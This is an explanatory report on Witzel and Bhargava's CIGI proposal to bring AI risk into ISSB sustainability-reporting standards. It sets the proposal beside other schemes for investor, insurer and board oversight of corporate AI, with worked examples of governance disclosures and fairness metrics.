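# Witzel and Bhargava's ESG-based approach to overseeing AI risk

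## The authors and the reporting standards they build on

Companies use environmental, social and governance (ESG) reports to publish information that their ordinary accounts leave out, such as their carbon emissions or their handling of customers' data. In *AI-Related Risk*, Mardi Witzel and Niraj Bhargava propose that companies also use these reports to disclose the risks of the artificial intelligence they build, buy or use. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank in Waterloo, Canada, published the paper in August 2023. Witzel and Bhargava address it mainly to the working groups of the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB), which writes global standards for such reports.

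### Witzel, Bhargava and NuEnergy.ai

Bhargava is co-founder and chief executive of NuEnergy.ai, an Ottawa company that advises organisations on governing AI and sells software for measuring it. According to EP&T Magazine's *NuEnergy.ai leads on the Governance of AI*, he holds a degree in systems design engineering and an MBA, has been a university professor and dean, and earlier ran technology companies that worked on electricity demand and voice recognition. Witzel was an associate at NuEnergy.ai when the paper appeared and came to the subject from ESG. Witzel had 20 years' experience in non-profit governance and sat on the board of PolyML, a private machine-learning firm. The two expected most of their readers to know either AI governance or ESG but not both, so the paper introduces each field.

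NuEnergy.ai, which decided early on to leave building AI to others, trains a client's leaders, works out a governance framework with them, and then measures the client's AI systems with its own software, the Machine Trust Platform. Communitech, which supports technology firms in the Waterloo region and has worked with Bhargava on a "Good AI" coalition, says the software scores a system on privacy, ethics, transparency and bias. The software then combines the scores into a single number and uses preset thresholds to place the system in a red, yellow or green zone. If a system lands in the red zone, NuEnergy.ai recommends a remedy, such as more training data to correct a historical gender or racial bias.

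The company repeats the measurement over time because models can drift. Communitech explains that a model can begin to perform differently, or worse, once its data go out of date or its inputs lose their relevance. Many of the systems that organisations buy cannot be inspected. For these, Bhargava says in VentureBeat's *NuEnergy.ai secures a patent on its framework for responsible AI governance*, the company generates test data and studies the model's inputs and outputs. Clients help write the questions behind the scores, and NuEnergy.ai agrees with each client on what counts as acceptable. A green score can therefore mean different things at different organisations, a kind of problem that common reporting standards are meant to solve.

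Much of the company's known business is with the Canadian government. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police ran the first official deployment of the platform, a pilot under a federal programme in which the government acts as first customer for Canadian inventions. Communitech reports that Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada and then Public Services and Procurement Canada signed up under the same programme. The company later joined a scheme that lets federal departments and, according to Communitech, Crown corporations buy the software directly. After the paper appeared, the company won a contract with Employment and Social Development Canada, which is modernising the delivery of federal benefits.

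NuEnergy.ai also sells to corporate boards. According to IT World Canada, it offers directors, especially members of risk committees, training combined with dashboards of results from the platform. The dashboards include Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that federal departments use to grade their automated decision systems. Bhargava advised boards to build on the way they already handle cyber risk and to put AI practices in place before a crisis.

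NuEnergy.ai stands to gain if firms have to measure their AI and report the results. When Bill C-27, an AI and privacy bill, was before the Canadian Parliament, one of the company's experts said that organisations covered by the bill would need monitoring and that the company's platform was evolving to help them comply. Witzel and Bhargava suggest a list of questions for companies to answer, including whether a third party has validated their AI metrics, and NuEnergy.ai presents itself as a third-party assessor. The paper states both authors' affiliations in its opening pages, and none of its eight recommendations names the platform.

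### What ESG reporting is

Witzel and Bhargava concede that no single definition of ESG fits every use. An investor may use it as a set of criteria for screening shares, and a manager as a set of standards for corporate behaviour. Witzel and Bhargava focus on what companies disclose, and they use "ESG reporting" and "sustainability reporting" as synonyms. The environmental part of a report might cover energy use and waste. The social part includes health and safety, human rights and customers' privacy, and the governance part includes business ethics and the management of systemic risks.

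Large listed companies are the most likely to publish ESG data. The paper cites a 2021 study that found that more than 90 per cent of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, published sustainability reports, although the quality of their data varied considerably. Private firms, government agencies and non-governmental organisations also publish ESG data.

In CIGI's *The Future of Standardized Sustainability Reporting* (2023), Tia Rebecca Driver, Amr ElAlfy and Olaf Weber trace social reporting to the late 1960s, when European companies began telling labour unions about pay and working conditions. Consumers, employees and regulators still want the information, and specialist agencies such as Sustainalytics publish ESG ratings. But many of the leading standards are now written primarily for investors, lenders and insurers, a change that Driver and her co-authors regard with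 some suspicion.

No company can report everything, so a reporting standard needs a test of what is important enough to include, which accountants call materiality. Under financial, or single, materiality, a company must disclose information if leaving it out could reasonably influence investors' decisions. Double materiality also requires the company to disclose its significant effects on people and the environment, whether or not they affect its finances.

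Suppose a supermarket chain uses an AI system to schedule its staff, and the system gives several thousand part-time workers two days' notice of their shifts. Local law permits this, no more workers quit than before, and the wage bill hardly changes. An investor who knew this would have no reason to value the shares differently, so under financial materiality the chain can leave the system out of its report. But the workers can no longer plan childcare or hold a second job, and under double materiality the chain would have to report that.

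The same system could later become a financial matter if the workers went on strike or a legislature banned short-notice rotas. Sarah Walkley makes the general point in TriplePundit's *Support for Global Sustainability Reporting Standards is Growing* (2026) that a company's effects on others can grow until they are financially material, as climate change has.

Witzel and Bhargava confine themselves to financial materiality, the investor test that the ISSB applies. They do not deny the merits of wider disclosure, but they see value in starting from the ISSB's position. In a paper CIGI had published three months earlier, Driver, ElAlfy and Weber instead wanted policy makers to set mandatory minimum requirements that included double materiality, because they feared that standards centred on financial materiality would narrow what companies disclose.

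### How the standards fit together

The headings under which companies would report on AI come from climate reporting. In 2015 the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, created the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD) to work out what companies should tell investors, lenders and insurers about climate risk. The task force published its recommendations two years later, grouped under four themes. As Driver and her co-authors describe them, governance covers who in the organisation oversees the risk, and strategy covers what the risk could do to the business and its financial plans. Risk management covers how the company identifies, assesses and handles the risk, and metrics and targets are the figures by which it judges its progress. None of the four themes is specific to climate, so other standard-setters could reuse them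 for other risks.

The IFRS Foundation, whose accounting standards are used in more than 140 countries, announced the ISSB in November 2021 to replace a confusing collection of rival frameworks with one global baseline. The new board adopted the task force's themes as the four core areas of its own standards and widened their scope from climate to sustainability-related risks and opportunities in general.

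Four broad headings leave a company a lot of room to choose what it says. The SASB Standards, named after the Sustainability Accounting Standards Board, are more specific. For each of 77 industries in 11 sectors, they list the topics most likely to affect a company's value, with metrics for each topic. The topics for clothing companies include supply chains and the sourcing of materials, and those for fuel cell makers include energy management and employee safety. A software company's metrics include the number of data breaches in the year and the percentage that involved personal information. The lists are a guide, and each company can still analyze for itself which topics are material to it.

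The SASB Standards came to the IFRS Foundation through two mergers, the second in August 2022, and the ISSB now revises them industry by industry. S&P Global reports in *Where does the world stand on ISSB adoption?* (2026) that the board is considering changes to six standards for technology and communications, partly because of AI.

The ISSB issued its first two standards in June 2023, for reporting years beginning on or after 1 January 2024. IFRS S1 sets the general requirements for disclosing sustainability-related risks and opportunities, and IFRS S2 covers only climate. An AI risk unrelated to climate would fall under IFRS S1.

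Witzel and Bhargava's paper came out two months after the final IFRS S1, but it relies throughout on the draft that the ISSB released for comment in March 2022 and describes the global standards as forthcoming. The paper's basic template still fits because the four core areas survived into the final standards, as S&P Global (2026) confirmed in a February update. Its references to what the ISSB's "draft guidance" contains are less reliable and need checking against the final text before use.

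### Where the standards apply

The ISSB's standards bind companies only where a government or regulator adopts them. S&P Global counted 35 jurisdictions that had done so by 22 July 2026, on a voluntary or mandatory basis, and 11 more that planned to. Asia Pacific leads, and the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants estimates that the region's adopters, including voluntary ones, produce around 47 per cent of global GDP, as Ellichipuram Umesh reports in *Asia Pacific leads adoption of sustainability reporting standards, finds ACCA* (2026).

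The United States and the European Union are outside this group. The US Securities and Exchange Commission proposed in May 2026 to rescind its climate disclosure rules, which had never taken effect. The EU has separate standards based on double materiality, and in March 2026 it greatly reduced the number of companies that must follow them. Brazil, an early adopter, replaced compulsory reporting in June with "comply or explain", which lets listed companies choose not to apply the standards if they explain why. South Korea, by contrast, lowered the size threshold above which listed companies must report from 2028.

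For a proposal about AI, the number of adopters matters less than which parts of the standards they have made compulsory. Many countries have started with climate. In Jordan, TriplePundit reports, IFRS S2 and the climate-related elements of IFRS S1 are mandatory from the 2026 fiscal year, and the rest of IFRS S1 is optional. Listed companies in the United Kingdom will have to report their direct emissions from 2028, on a comply-or-explain basis, but other sustainability matters only from 2030. New Zealand proposes to adopt only the climate parts of IFRS S1. If the ISSB added AI to IFRS S1, its general standard, companies in a climate-only country could ignore the addition, so the figure of 35 jurisdictions overstates the proposal's reach. China differs in having favoured double materiality in its version of the standards, so the supermarket's rotas might well belong in a Chinese report.

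Adoption is also a poor measure of how companies use the data they collect. The accountants' association, which drew on interviews and roundtables with 44 professionals and experts, found that many companies in Asia Pacific still treat sustainability disclosure as a compliance exercise and that finance departments do not consistently use the data to assess risks. Witzel and Bhargava expected ESG reporting on AI to go further, leading chief financial officers to set up systems and controls for monitoring the technology.

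The standards are voluntary in Canada, the authors' own country. In December 2024 the Canadian Sustainability Standards Board issued national standards generally in line with the ISSB's. Four months later the country's securities regulators, the Canadian Securities Administrators, announced in *CSA updates market on approach to climate-related and diversity-related disclosure projects* that they were pausing work on a mandatory climate rule, citing uncertainty and worries about competitiveness. They pointed out that securities law already requires companies to disclose material climate risks, as it does other material information. By the same reasoning, a Canadian company must already disclose an AI risk that is material to its business, but no rule requires it to use the ISSB's four headings or any particular metrics.

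The pause was still in place in November 2026. That month, Eugene Ellmen reported in *Canada is aligning with Europe. Will that include compulsory climate reporting?* that the Shareholder Association for Research and Education, an investor group, wanted regulators to end it. The group says 13 of Canada's 15 largest trading partners require companies to disclose climate data.

Some Canadian companies are moving towards the new standards without being required to. The Institute for Sustainable Finance examined 212 companies in Canada's main share index and found that they refer to older frameworks less often as they turn to the Canadian standards or their international equivalents. According to Sustainability Online's *Canadian firms are consolidating sustainability reporting, says ISF* (2026), the institute says this may mean that companies are converging on a single approach, or that some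 are simply reporting less. The share that disclose at least some emissions from their suppliers and customers has risen to 56 per cent, but other measures have stayed flat or fallen. One of the institute's researchers expects the quality of disclosure to keep varying as long as disclosure is voluntary.

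## Witzel and Bhargava's case for reporting AI risk to investors

Witzel and Bhargava base their case on risks that show up late in a company's accounts. Companies used to call lawsuits, new regulation and reputational damage "non-financial" risks. Advocates of ESG call them "pre-financial" because they expect them to reach the accounts eventually. Suppose a bank installs an AI system that turns down good borrowers. That year's accounts show nothing unusual. The cost appears only when customers sue or a regulator imposes a fine, and by then an investor who relied on the accounts has already bought the shares.

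Many investors could not have asked the bank about the system beforehand. The ISSB noted in its *Basis for Conclusions on IFRS S1* that many people who use financial reports cannot require a company to give them information directly and depend on what it publishes.

### AI as an asset and a risk

Physical assets now account for little of the market value of large US companies. Witzel and Bhargava cite estimates by Ocean Tomo, an intellectual-property firm, that intangible assets made up 17 per cent of the S&P 500's market value in 1975 and 84 per cent in 2015. Ocean Tomo's estimate for the end of 2025 was about 92 per cent. Witzel and Bhargava count AI among these intangible assets, alongside intellectual property, reputation and the skills of the workforce. They think AI could become one of a company's most valuable assets because it helps the company get more out of the others.

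Ocean Tomo's figures show that property and equipment explain little of a large company's price, but not how much of the rest comes from AI. Ocean Tomo subtracts a company's net tangible assets from its market value and counts everything left over as intangible, which includes investors' hopes as well as patents and software. The intangible share of market value rose fastest between 1985 and 2005, from 32 to 79 per cent, before the first wave of AI adoption, which Witzel and Bhargava date to the late 2000s.

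A company whose value depends on AI is also exposed to AI's failures. Witzel and Bhargava separate direct effects, such as discrimination against a customer or the loss of jobs, from slower ones, such as employees losing skills they no longer practise. They expect regulation to lag behind the technology, so a board that only complies with the law will miss some of these risks. They also acknowledge that one firm can push costs onto other companies in the same investor's portfolio, but they leave disclosure of those costs for later.

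### Four features of AI risk

Banks have used models for decades to set prices and detect fraud, so Witzel and Bhargava need to explain why AI requires anything new. They name four features of AI, beginning with speed and scale. A biased loan officer can harm a few hundred applicants a year, but a model with the same bias could reject that many in minutes.

AI also gives power to the people who have it. Once a company uses a model in its operations, the model's output affects people. Because that output is based on data, managers are likely to automate more of their decisions.

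A machine-learning system also carries different risks at each stage of its life cycle, which runs from data collection through design, development and deployment to monitoring and disposal. Witzel and Bhargava give the example of a model trained on winter temperatures, which makes different predictions from one trained on summer temperatures. When the season changes, the winter model drifts and may need retraining.

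The last feature is ethics. The public expects AI to be fair, safe and explainable, which companies can struggle to achieve. Neural networks produce results that even their developers may not be able to explain, and data that cross a border can fall under different laws and moral standards.

An AI system's life cycle is the strongest reason for regular reporting, because a system that passed every test at launch can fail a year later. Speed and scale are less distinctive of AI, since an ordinary payroll program can also repeat a mistake thousands of times.

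All four features describe what Witzel and Bhargava called narrow AI. They put ChatGPT in this class and compared it to a "smart digital librarian". They thought the main danger was poor management and that nothing in the technology of 2023 should enable AI to escape human control. AI has since advanced well beyond the systems they had in mind, and none of their sample questions for companies is about losing control of a system.

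### The analogy with climate reporting

By 2023 companies had plenty of advice on AI. Witzel and Bhargava cite a catalogue of hundreds of national policy initiatives from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. They found that most of the leading ethical frameworks share the same principles, including transparency, fairness and accountability. They also report, on evidence they admit is anecdotal, that many companies had adopted their own principles but far fewer had worked out the procedures, measures and lines of responsibility needed to put them into effect.

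Climate reporting was further ahead, and the ISSB has since turned the climate task force's themes into detailed requirements. *IFRS S2 Climate-related Disclosures* (2023) requires a company to report its gross greenhouse gas emissions in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, normally measured using a protocol named in the standard. The company must also report any climate targets it has set and its progress towards them. Witzel and Bhargava hoped that AI reporting could develop in the same way, into procedures that companies actually carry out, in one format across countries.

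The analogy with climate reporting holds better for governance than for measurement. Investors can compare a steelmaker with an airline by the tonnes of carbon dioxide each emits. Witzel and Bhargava offer no comparable unit for AI risk and leave each company to choose and explain its own metrics.

Even with an agreed unit, the data can be poor. Tincello (2026) reported in *AI Eases Climate Reporting, but Human Oversight Remains* that EcoVadis, a sustainability ratings firm, assessed more than 56,000 companies and found that only 4 per cent used primary data from suppliers to calculate their supply-chain emissions. A company that buys its AI would similarly depend on its supplier for information, such as what data went into the model.

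### The scheme and its eight recommendations

Merely using AI somewhere in the business would not oblige a company to report on it. Witzel and Bhargava expect that information about AI becomes material above some threshold, though they do not say where it lies. Above the threshold, they see three kinds of information that investors need:

- the company's overall strategy, policies and processes for AI
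- the policies and processes for each use case, meaning one particular application of AI, such as screening job applicants
- measures of performance at both levels

Witzel and Bhargava want reporting at both the company and business-unit levels because a company usually sets its AI strategy centrally, while its business units apply AI systems to their own problems. A report that covered only the central policy could miss a badly run system in one division.

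Witzel and Bhargava make eight recommendations to the ISSB, two of which set the scope. They recommend that the ISSB include the risks of developing, buying and using AI in its global baseline, and that it consult stakeholders on a definition of AI. The definition would affect who has to report. They quote two surveys from 2022, one putting the share of organisations using AI at 50 to 60 per cent and the other at 35 per cent. Different samples probably explain some of the gap, but respondents may also have had different ideas of what counts as AI.

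Witzel and Bhargava make three recommendations about the content of the standards. They recommend that the ISSB consider both general and industry-specific disclosures. For the general disclosures, they suggest adapting the questions in the ISSB's draft of IFRS S1 to AI, under the four core areas of governance, strategy, risk management, and metrics and targets. For the industry-specific disclosures, they suggest that the ISSB check whether the SASB Standards cover the AI risks that the general questions are likely to miss, including those that differ between industries or between developers and users.

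The remaining three fit the duties to the company. Each company would publish an "Organizational AI Statement of Context" describing its role with AI and how intensively it is involved. A company might develop AI, buy it or host it on a platform, either for its own use or for others. Witzel and Bhargava suggest borrowing from ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, under which organisations begin by examining their own circumstances and the needs of interested parties.

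The statement of context would influence what else the company has to disclose, and a system of tiers or thresholds would spare companies that use only low-risk AI. A company that uses little AI could cover it within its general sustainability disclosures. Witzel and Bhargava would encourage a company that works intensively with AI, or uses it in high-risk ways, to make separate AI disclosures. Similarly, the ISSB already allows a company that oversees all its sustainability risks together to describe that oversight once, instead of repeating it for climate.

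Witzel and Bhargava make firm recommendations on scope, the definition and the statement of context. In the other five, they only ask the ISSB to consider or evaluate something, and they propose no cut-off between light and intensive use.

### The gap in the software standard

To see whether the SASB Standards already cover AI, Witzel and Bhargava examine the standard for software and IT services, the industry where they expect the most overlap. This standard covers six topics: the environmental footprint of hardware, customers' privacy, data security, the workforce, competitive behaviour and systemic risks. On privacy, a company reports figures such as the number of users whose information it uses for secondary purposes and its losses from privacy lawsuits. On security, it reports the number of data breaches and describes how it deals with the risk.

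None of these figures shows whether an AI system treats people fairly. A software company whose product ranks job applicants and marks women down could still report a spotless record on both topics, as long as nobody steals the data or sues over privacy. Witzel and Bhargava would add questions about the data, model and outcomes of each use case. These would cover explainability, fairness, bias and accuracy, as well as the different stages of the life cycle. The company would also describe how it manages the quality and risks of its AI as a whole.

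The metrics for systemic risk have a similar gap. The ISSB's *[Draft] IFRS S2 Climate-related Disclosures Appendix B Industry-based disclosure requirements* (2022) reproduces part of the software standard. Its description of the industry lists machine learning among new business models, but its figures for technology failures count only interruptions. A "performance issue" is downtime that interrupts a cloud service for more than 10 minutes and up to 30, and a "service disruption" is a longer interruption, so neither count includes wrong answers from a model that stays online.

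Linklaters' *ISSB updates SASB standards* explains that IFRS S1 requires companies to refer to and consider the industry lists in the SASB Standards when they identify their sustainability risks. A software company that worked through the six topics on its list would find none devoted to AI.

The ISSB has changed the standards since the paper appeared, but its December 2023 update mainly replaced references to specific countries' rules. According to the ISSB's *Enhancing the SASB Standards*, the board proposed in July 2025 to overhaul nine standards and make narrower changes to 41 others, and in March 2026 it proposed changes to three more. In May 2026 it discussed responses on mining and processed foods but made no decisions. It is considering changes to the technology standards, partly because of AI, and these would give it a chance to close the gap.

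### Separate questions for developers and deployers

Witzel and Bhargava expect most industries to face material AI risks within a decade, so they favour adding AI topics across the SASB Standards and applying them differently by industry. They also suspect that companies that develop AI face different risks from those that deploy it in their own operations. They offer 16 sample questions, ten about developers and six about deployers.

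A developer would explain why it chose its training data, how it trained the algorithm, how people checked the model and how far it can account for the model's decisions. It would describe its programmers' qualifications, the ethical and legal considerations behind the design, and the training it gives customers. It would disclose any breach of AI law, and any breach or lawsuit a customer suffered because of a fault in the product. It would also report the energy it uses to train models, which is more specific than the total energy consumption in the software standard.

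Witzel and Bhargava suggest two disclosures for companies that deploy AI. A company would report where it uses machine learning and how it has changed its governance as a result. It would also report how it monitors drift and how often drift occurs. Their other four questions are for the people who write the standards, including whether individuals have a right to know that a machine made a decision about them and whether existing privacy and security metrics are good enough for AI. The scheme is therefore less complete for deployers than for developers, although far more companies use AI than build it.

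Witzel and Bhargava leave open whether intensive developers should have their own industry standard. They would decide by comparing developers' risks with those of other companies across the five dimensions of the SASB Standards: environment, social capital, human capital, business model and innovation, and leadership and governance. A separate standard would make sense if developers' material topics proved distinct enough. It would make developers easier to compare with one another, but a company that trains models and earns most of its money from advertising or online retail would fall under two standards.

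### How the questions would create accountability

Witzel and Bhargava rely on questions in their appendix rather than prescribing an AI committee or assigning the subject to an existing one. They adapted the questions from the ISSB's draft, and most of those on governance have a close counterpart in the climate standard now in force.

| Subject | What the ISSB requires on climate | What Witzel and Bhargava would ask on AI |
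|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Which body or individual is responsible | Whether one body is responsible and, if so, which |
| Mandate | How terms of reference and policies reflect the responsibility | The same |
| Skills | How the body determines whether suitable skills are available or will be developed | How the body ensures suitable skills |
| Targets | How the body oversees targets and progress, and whether pay policies include the metrics | How the body sets targets, including ethical ones, and monitors progress |
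| Delegation | Whether a particular manager or management committee has the role, and how the company oversees them | How responsibility passes down to individual use cases |
| Information | How, and how often, the body hears about the risks | No equivalent |
| Data | No equivalent | How the body works with the one in charge of data governance |

Questions like these can change a company before anyone reads its report. If nobody oversees AI, the directors must either publish that fact or put somebody in charge before the deadline. If a committee oversees AI but none of its members understands the subject, the directors face the same choice when they answer the question on skills. The pressure depends on how much they mind giving an embarrassing answer, since a company could answer the question about oversight by truthfully saying that no single body is responsible.

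Under strategy, the company would explain how AI could affect its business model, cash flows and cost of capital over the short, medium and long term, and how well it could adjust. For climate, the ISSB goes further and requires companies to test their resilience using scenario analysis. Under risk management, the company would explain how it identifies, assesses and monitors AI risks, at which level it does so, and how far this work is part of its overall risk management.

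Witzel and Bhargava hope that reporting will make chief financial officers accountable for controls over AI, but they do not explain how, and none of their appendix questions mentions the chief financial officer. The most likely mechanism is that chief financial officers, who are responsible for the accounts, will also want controls over reported AI metrics if investors read them alongside the accounts.

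### A manufacturer's report

Witzel and Bhargava warn against judging AI risk by industry alone. A manufacturer may use AI to run its robots, screen résumés and protect workers on the plant floor, so it may have material AI risks even though, unlike a bank, it seems not to. The following example, with invented details and figures, shows how the scheme might work at such a company.

The manufacturer buys its robots and its résumé-screening software, and its own engineers have built a camera system that stops a machine when a worker comes too close. In its statement of context, the company reports that it procures two AI applications and develops a third, all for its own use. If it used only the robots, it might count as a light user. But the screening software affects people's livelihoods and the camera system protects workers' lives, so a tiered system would probably place the company among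 those that make separate AI disclosures.

Under governance, the company reports that the board's audit committee oversees AI and has recruited a member who knows machine learning. The head of human resources answers to the committee for the screening software, and the plant manager answers to it for the cameras. Under strategy, the company explains that a discrimination suit could be expensive and that a fault in the cameras could halt production. Under risk management, it reports that it tests both systems every quarter because the mix of applicants and the layout of the plant keep changing.

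For the screening software, the company chooses a fairness metric that compares the rates at which women and men pass. In the first year, 2,000 men and 1,200 women apply. The software passes 500 of the men, or 25 per cent, and 216 of the women, or 18 per cent. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.72, where 1 would mean equal rates. The company sets a target of at least 0.90 for the following year and has the supplier retrain the model. In the second year, 475 of 1,900 men pass, again 25 per cent, and 286 of 1,300 women, or 22 per cent. The ratio rises to 0.88, and the company reports that it has improved but missed its target.

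In the appendix, the company would also disclose how it defined the metric, how it calculated the target and whether a third party validated the metric. An investor would need those details because another definition of fairness could give a different result. Even a ratio of 1 could conceal discrimination if the women who applied were better qualified on average than the men. The company would have to compare applicants with similar qualifications to find it.

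Witzel and Bhargava also suggest that companies could aggregate the metrics for individual use cases. If the manufacturer averaged its fairness score with scores for the robots and cameras, an investor might never see the 0.72. The manufacturer could also leave out the ratio if it judged that a discrimination suit would cost too little to influence investors' decisions.

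## Other proposals for corporate oversight of AI

Under Witzel and Bhargava's scheme, a company picks its own AI metrics, decides which of them matter to investors and writes the report. Other proposals give some of that work to others, such as investment analysts, insurers, auditors or governments. Several also reject the idea that a company need only report what could influence investors.

### Other ways to join AI and ESG

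In *AI Human Impact* (2020), James Brusseau, a philosopher at Pace University, proposes that investment analysts score companies whose business depends on AI. Brusseau thinks the usual ESG categories suit factories better than software. Those categories concern groups, such as farmers in poor countries or women on the shop floor, whereas AI systems work on one person at a time, using data about that person's habits and weaknesses.

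The analyst scores the company on nine indicators, giving 0 for inadequate, 1 for neutral or immaterial, and 2 for good. The indicators cover personal freedom (autonomy, dignity and privacy), social wellbeing (fairness, solidarity and sustainability) and technical trustworthiness (performance, safety and accountability). Personal freedom counts double, so the maximum is 24, and dividing the total by 2.4 gives a mark out of ten. On autonomy, for example, a film service would score low if it only recommended more of what viewers already watch, and high if it helped them find films they would never have looked for.

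Brusseau concedes that no company reports on autonomy, so analysts would have to infer it from public information. The total score can also hide a serious failing. Suppose a recruitment firm earns full marks on everything except fairness, where it gets 0 because its software marks women down. It would still get 22 points, or 9.2 out of ten. Investors who care about fairness would have to look at the separate scores, as Brusseau allows.

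Henrik Skaug Sætra, a Norwegian political theorist who used to advise companies on sustainability, would still have companies write the reports on their own AI. *The AI ESG protocol* (Sætra, 2023) offers them a tool for evaluating and disclosing its effects. In the Pondering AI interview *AI for Sustainable Development with Henrik Skaug Sætra*, Sætra complained that a company could satisfy all the main reporting frameworks without explaining what its AI does to people. Sætra had read Google's and Microsoft's sustainability reports and found uninformative figures and unsystematic boasting about good works.

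Sætra proposes a protocol with three tiers of questions. Every company answers the general questions, which cover topics such as greenhouse gas emissions and board diversity. The other two tiers cover the company's sector and its particular activities in more detail. Many answers would be short texts, because Sætra doubts that numbers can capture everything that matters. Like Witzel and Bhargava's scheme, the protocol adds to existing frameworks, but Sætra favours double materiality. Sætra expects little from corporate goodwill and wants regulation to prevent the worst conduct and disclosure to help shareholders punish the rest.

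The most practical of these tools comes from Alphinity, an Australian fund manager, and CSIRO, the country's national science agency. Alphinity and CSIRO's *The intersection of Responsible AI and ESG* (2024) is a framework in three parts, which investors can use separately or together:

- **Use cases.** The investor looks up the company's applications in a list of 27, spread over nine sectors. Each has a high, medium or low rating, based on regulatory risk, environmental and social effects, and whether the effects could spread through an industry or the whole economy.
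- **Governance.** The investor checks ten indicators, such as whether the board is responsible for AI, whether the company publishes its AI policy and whether it tracks incidents. A company that meets three or fewer is weak, and one that meets eight or more is strong.
- **Deep dive.** For companies with risky uses or poor governance, the investor puts up to 42 detailed questions to the company's own experts, grouped under Australia's eight AI ethics principles.

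In a worked example, an investor examines a consumer company that uses AI to trace its supplies and plans to use it in marketing and customer service. Both uses rate as medium risk. The company meets five of the ten governance indicators. It has banned high-risk uses such as facial recognition in its shops, but it has not published an AI policy. The deep dive finds weak evidence of privacy audits. The investor ends up with four requests for management, including a published policy and a social impact assessment. Witzel and Bhargava's report would give this investor some of the same facts but would not involve a conversation.

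Of the 28 listed companies interviewed for Alphinity and CSIRO's research, about 40 per cent had an internal policy on responsible AI and only 10 per cent, or roughly three companies, had published one. These figures probably overstate how common such policies are in business as a whole. Perera, Lee and colleagues (2024) report in *Achieving Responsible AI through ESG* that the team invited more than 100 companies, and that those that declined often said their work on responsible AI was immature. ESG specialists and investors conducted the interviews, so companies also had a reason to make a good impression.

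A Canadian proposal focuses on employees. In *Aligning Sustainability Disclosure Standards with Trustworthy AI Governance*, Hubert, De Marcellis-Warin and colleagues (2025) start from a pledge on AI in the world of work, endorsed in 2025. They match its six commitments to ESG indicators that companies already know, on matters such as working conditions, training, bias and personal information, and identify where no good indicator exists. They want a Franco-Canadian forum to develop voluntary indicators and coordinate comments to the ISSB, including on its work on the SASB Standards.

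The most recent proposal, Partnership on AI's *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026), is also the most similar to Witzel and Bhargava's. In July, the non-profit coalition published it as a draft for testing. It uses almost the same four headings and adds questions that an investor might well ask today, such as what share of revenue comes from high-risk uses, how contracts divide liability between the company and its suppliers, and whether executives lose pay when AI goes wrong.

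Witzel and Bhargava ask the ISSB to bring AI into its standards, while Partnership on AI tells companies how to report under existing standards. No European, ISSB or Global Reporting Initiative standard has a topic devoted to AI. But IFRS S1 already covers material AI risks, and the European standards require a company to write its own disclosure when a material topic is missing. On this reading, companies in countries that fully apply IFRS S1 do not need to wait for the ISSB. They still lack a common set of questions, and Partnership on AI cannot compel anyone to use its own.

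| Proposal | Who does the work | What they produce | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Witzel and Bhargava | The company | AI disclosures under the ISSB's headings | Investors, and a third party if the company hires one |
| Brusseau | An investment analyst | A mark out of ten | Other analysts, from public information |
| Sætra | The company | Answers in three tiers | Shareholders and other stakeholders |
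| Alphinity and CSIRO | An investor | A risk rating, a governance score and a deep dive | The company's own experts, in conversation |
| Hubert and colleagues | The company | Voluntary indicators on AI at work | Readers of the indicators |
| Partnership on AI | The company | AI content for existing reports | Investors and other stakeholders |

### Insurance, audits, procurement and due diligence

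All these proposals rely on somebody reading the information and acting on it. *AI Governance through Markets* (Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) describes four ways this could happen. An insurer can charge a careless company more or refuse to cover it. An auditor can test the company's claims. A large customer can make safety a condition of the contract, as the American military does with its suppliers. Investors can carry out due diligence by examining a company's models and legal exposure before they invest.

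Witzel and Bhargava use commercial property as their example of insurance. When premiums rose in areas prone to natural disasters, some owners fitted new roofs to get better rates. Their example of auditing is Zoom. After its video calls drew criticism during the pandemic, the company brought in outside security firms and then strengthened its encryption.

A company might care about risk because it makes an investment less valuable to risk-averse investors. The risk-adjusted value of an investment is E(X) − λσ(X), where E(X) is the expected return, σ(X) is the spread of possible returns and λ is the investor's aversion to risk. For an investor whose λ is 0.5, a project with an expected return of $10 million and a spread of $6 million is worth $7 million. If better controls cut the spread to $2 million, the project is worth $9 million, although the expected return has not changed.

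Moreira Tomei and his co-authors then let λ depend on how much less the investor knows than the company, a gap that can raise or lower λ. With one unit of missing information and a sensitivity of 0.5 in either direction, the same $7 million project looks worth about $5 million to a nervous investor and $8.2 million to an overconfident one. Standard disclosures should bring both valuations closer to $7 million.

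The weakness is in E(X), the investor's private return. It leaves out harm to outsiders unless somebody adds it, and an investor has little reason to do so if the company will never have to pay. Moreira Tomei and colleagues accept that markets alone cannot protect the public. Their own example of due diligence also warns that investors may act only after the harm is done. They credit investors with forcing BP to disclose more after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, but by then the company had lost 55 per cent of its market value.

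Insurers would also find AI risk much harder to spread than the risk of a fire in one building. Many companies build their products on the same few models, so one fault could produce claims from all of them at once.

For developers of large models, the proposal by Moreira Tomei and his co-authors includes figures that investors could compare, such as quarterly spending on computing for each stage of training, for safety work and for running the finished model. Witzel and Bhargava propose no measure as uniform. High spending on safety work would show effort, but would not necessarily mean that the model is safe. Both proposals would spare some companies, with Witzel and Bhargava's based on how intensively a company uses AI and Moreira Tomei and his co-authors' based on its size. The latter cite research in which a 200 per cent rise in compliance costs turned a start-up's 13 per cent operating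 margin into a 7 per cent loss.

### Directors, ethics boards and ISO 42001

Directors already have a legal duty to monitor their company's main risks. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, the leading case is *Caremark* (1996). Directors breach the duty if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system that brings serious risks to their attention, or if they have such a system and knowingly ignore its warnings. Shareholders enforce the duty by suing on the company's behalf.

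Shareholders who sue directors for failed oversight seldom win, because they must prove bad faith, not just poor judgement. But in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) the Delaware Supreme Court let a case proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a deadly listeria outbreak. The board had no food safety committee and no regular procedure for discussing food safety, although the company made only food. Shareholders could make a similar argument against the directors of a lender that uses AI to decide every loan if the board never discusses it. The argument would be much weaker against the directors of a retailer that uses AI to draft advertisements.

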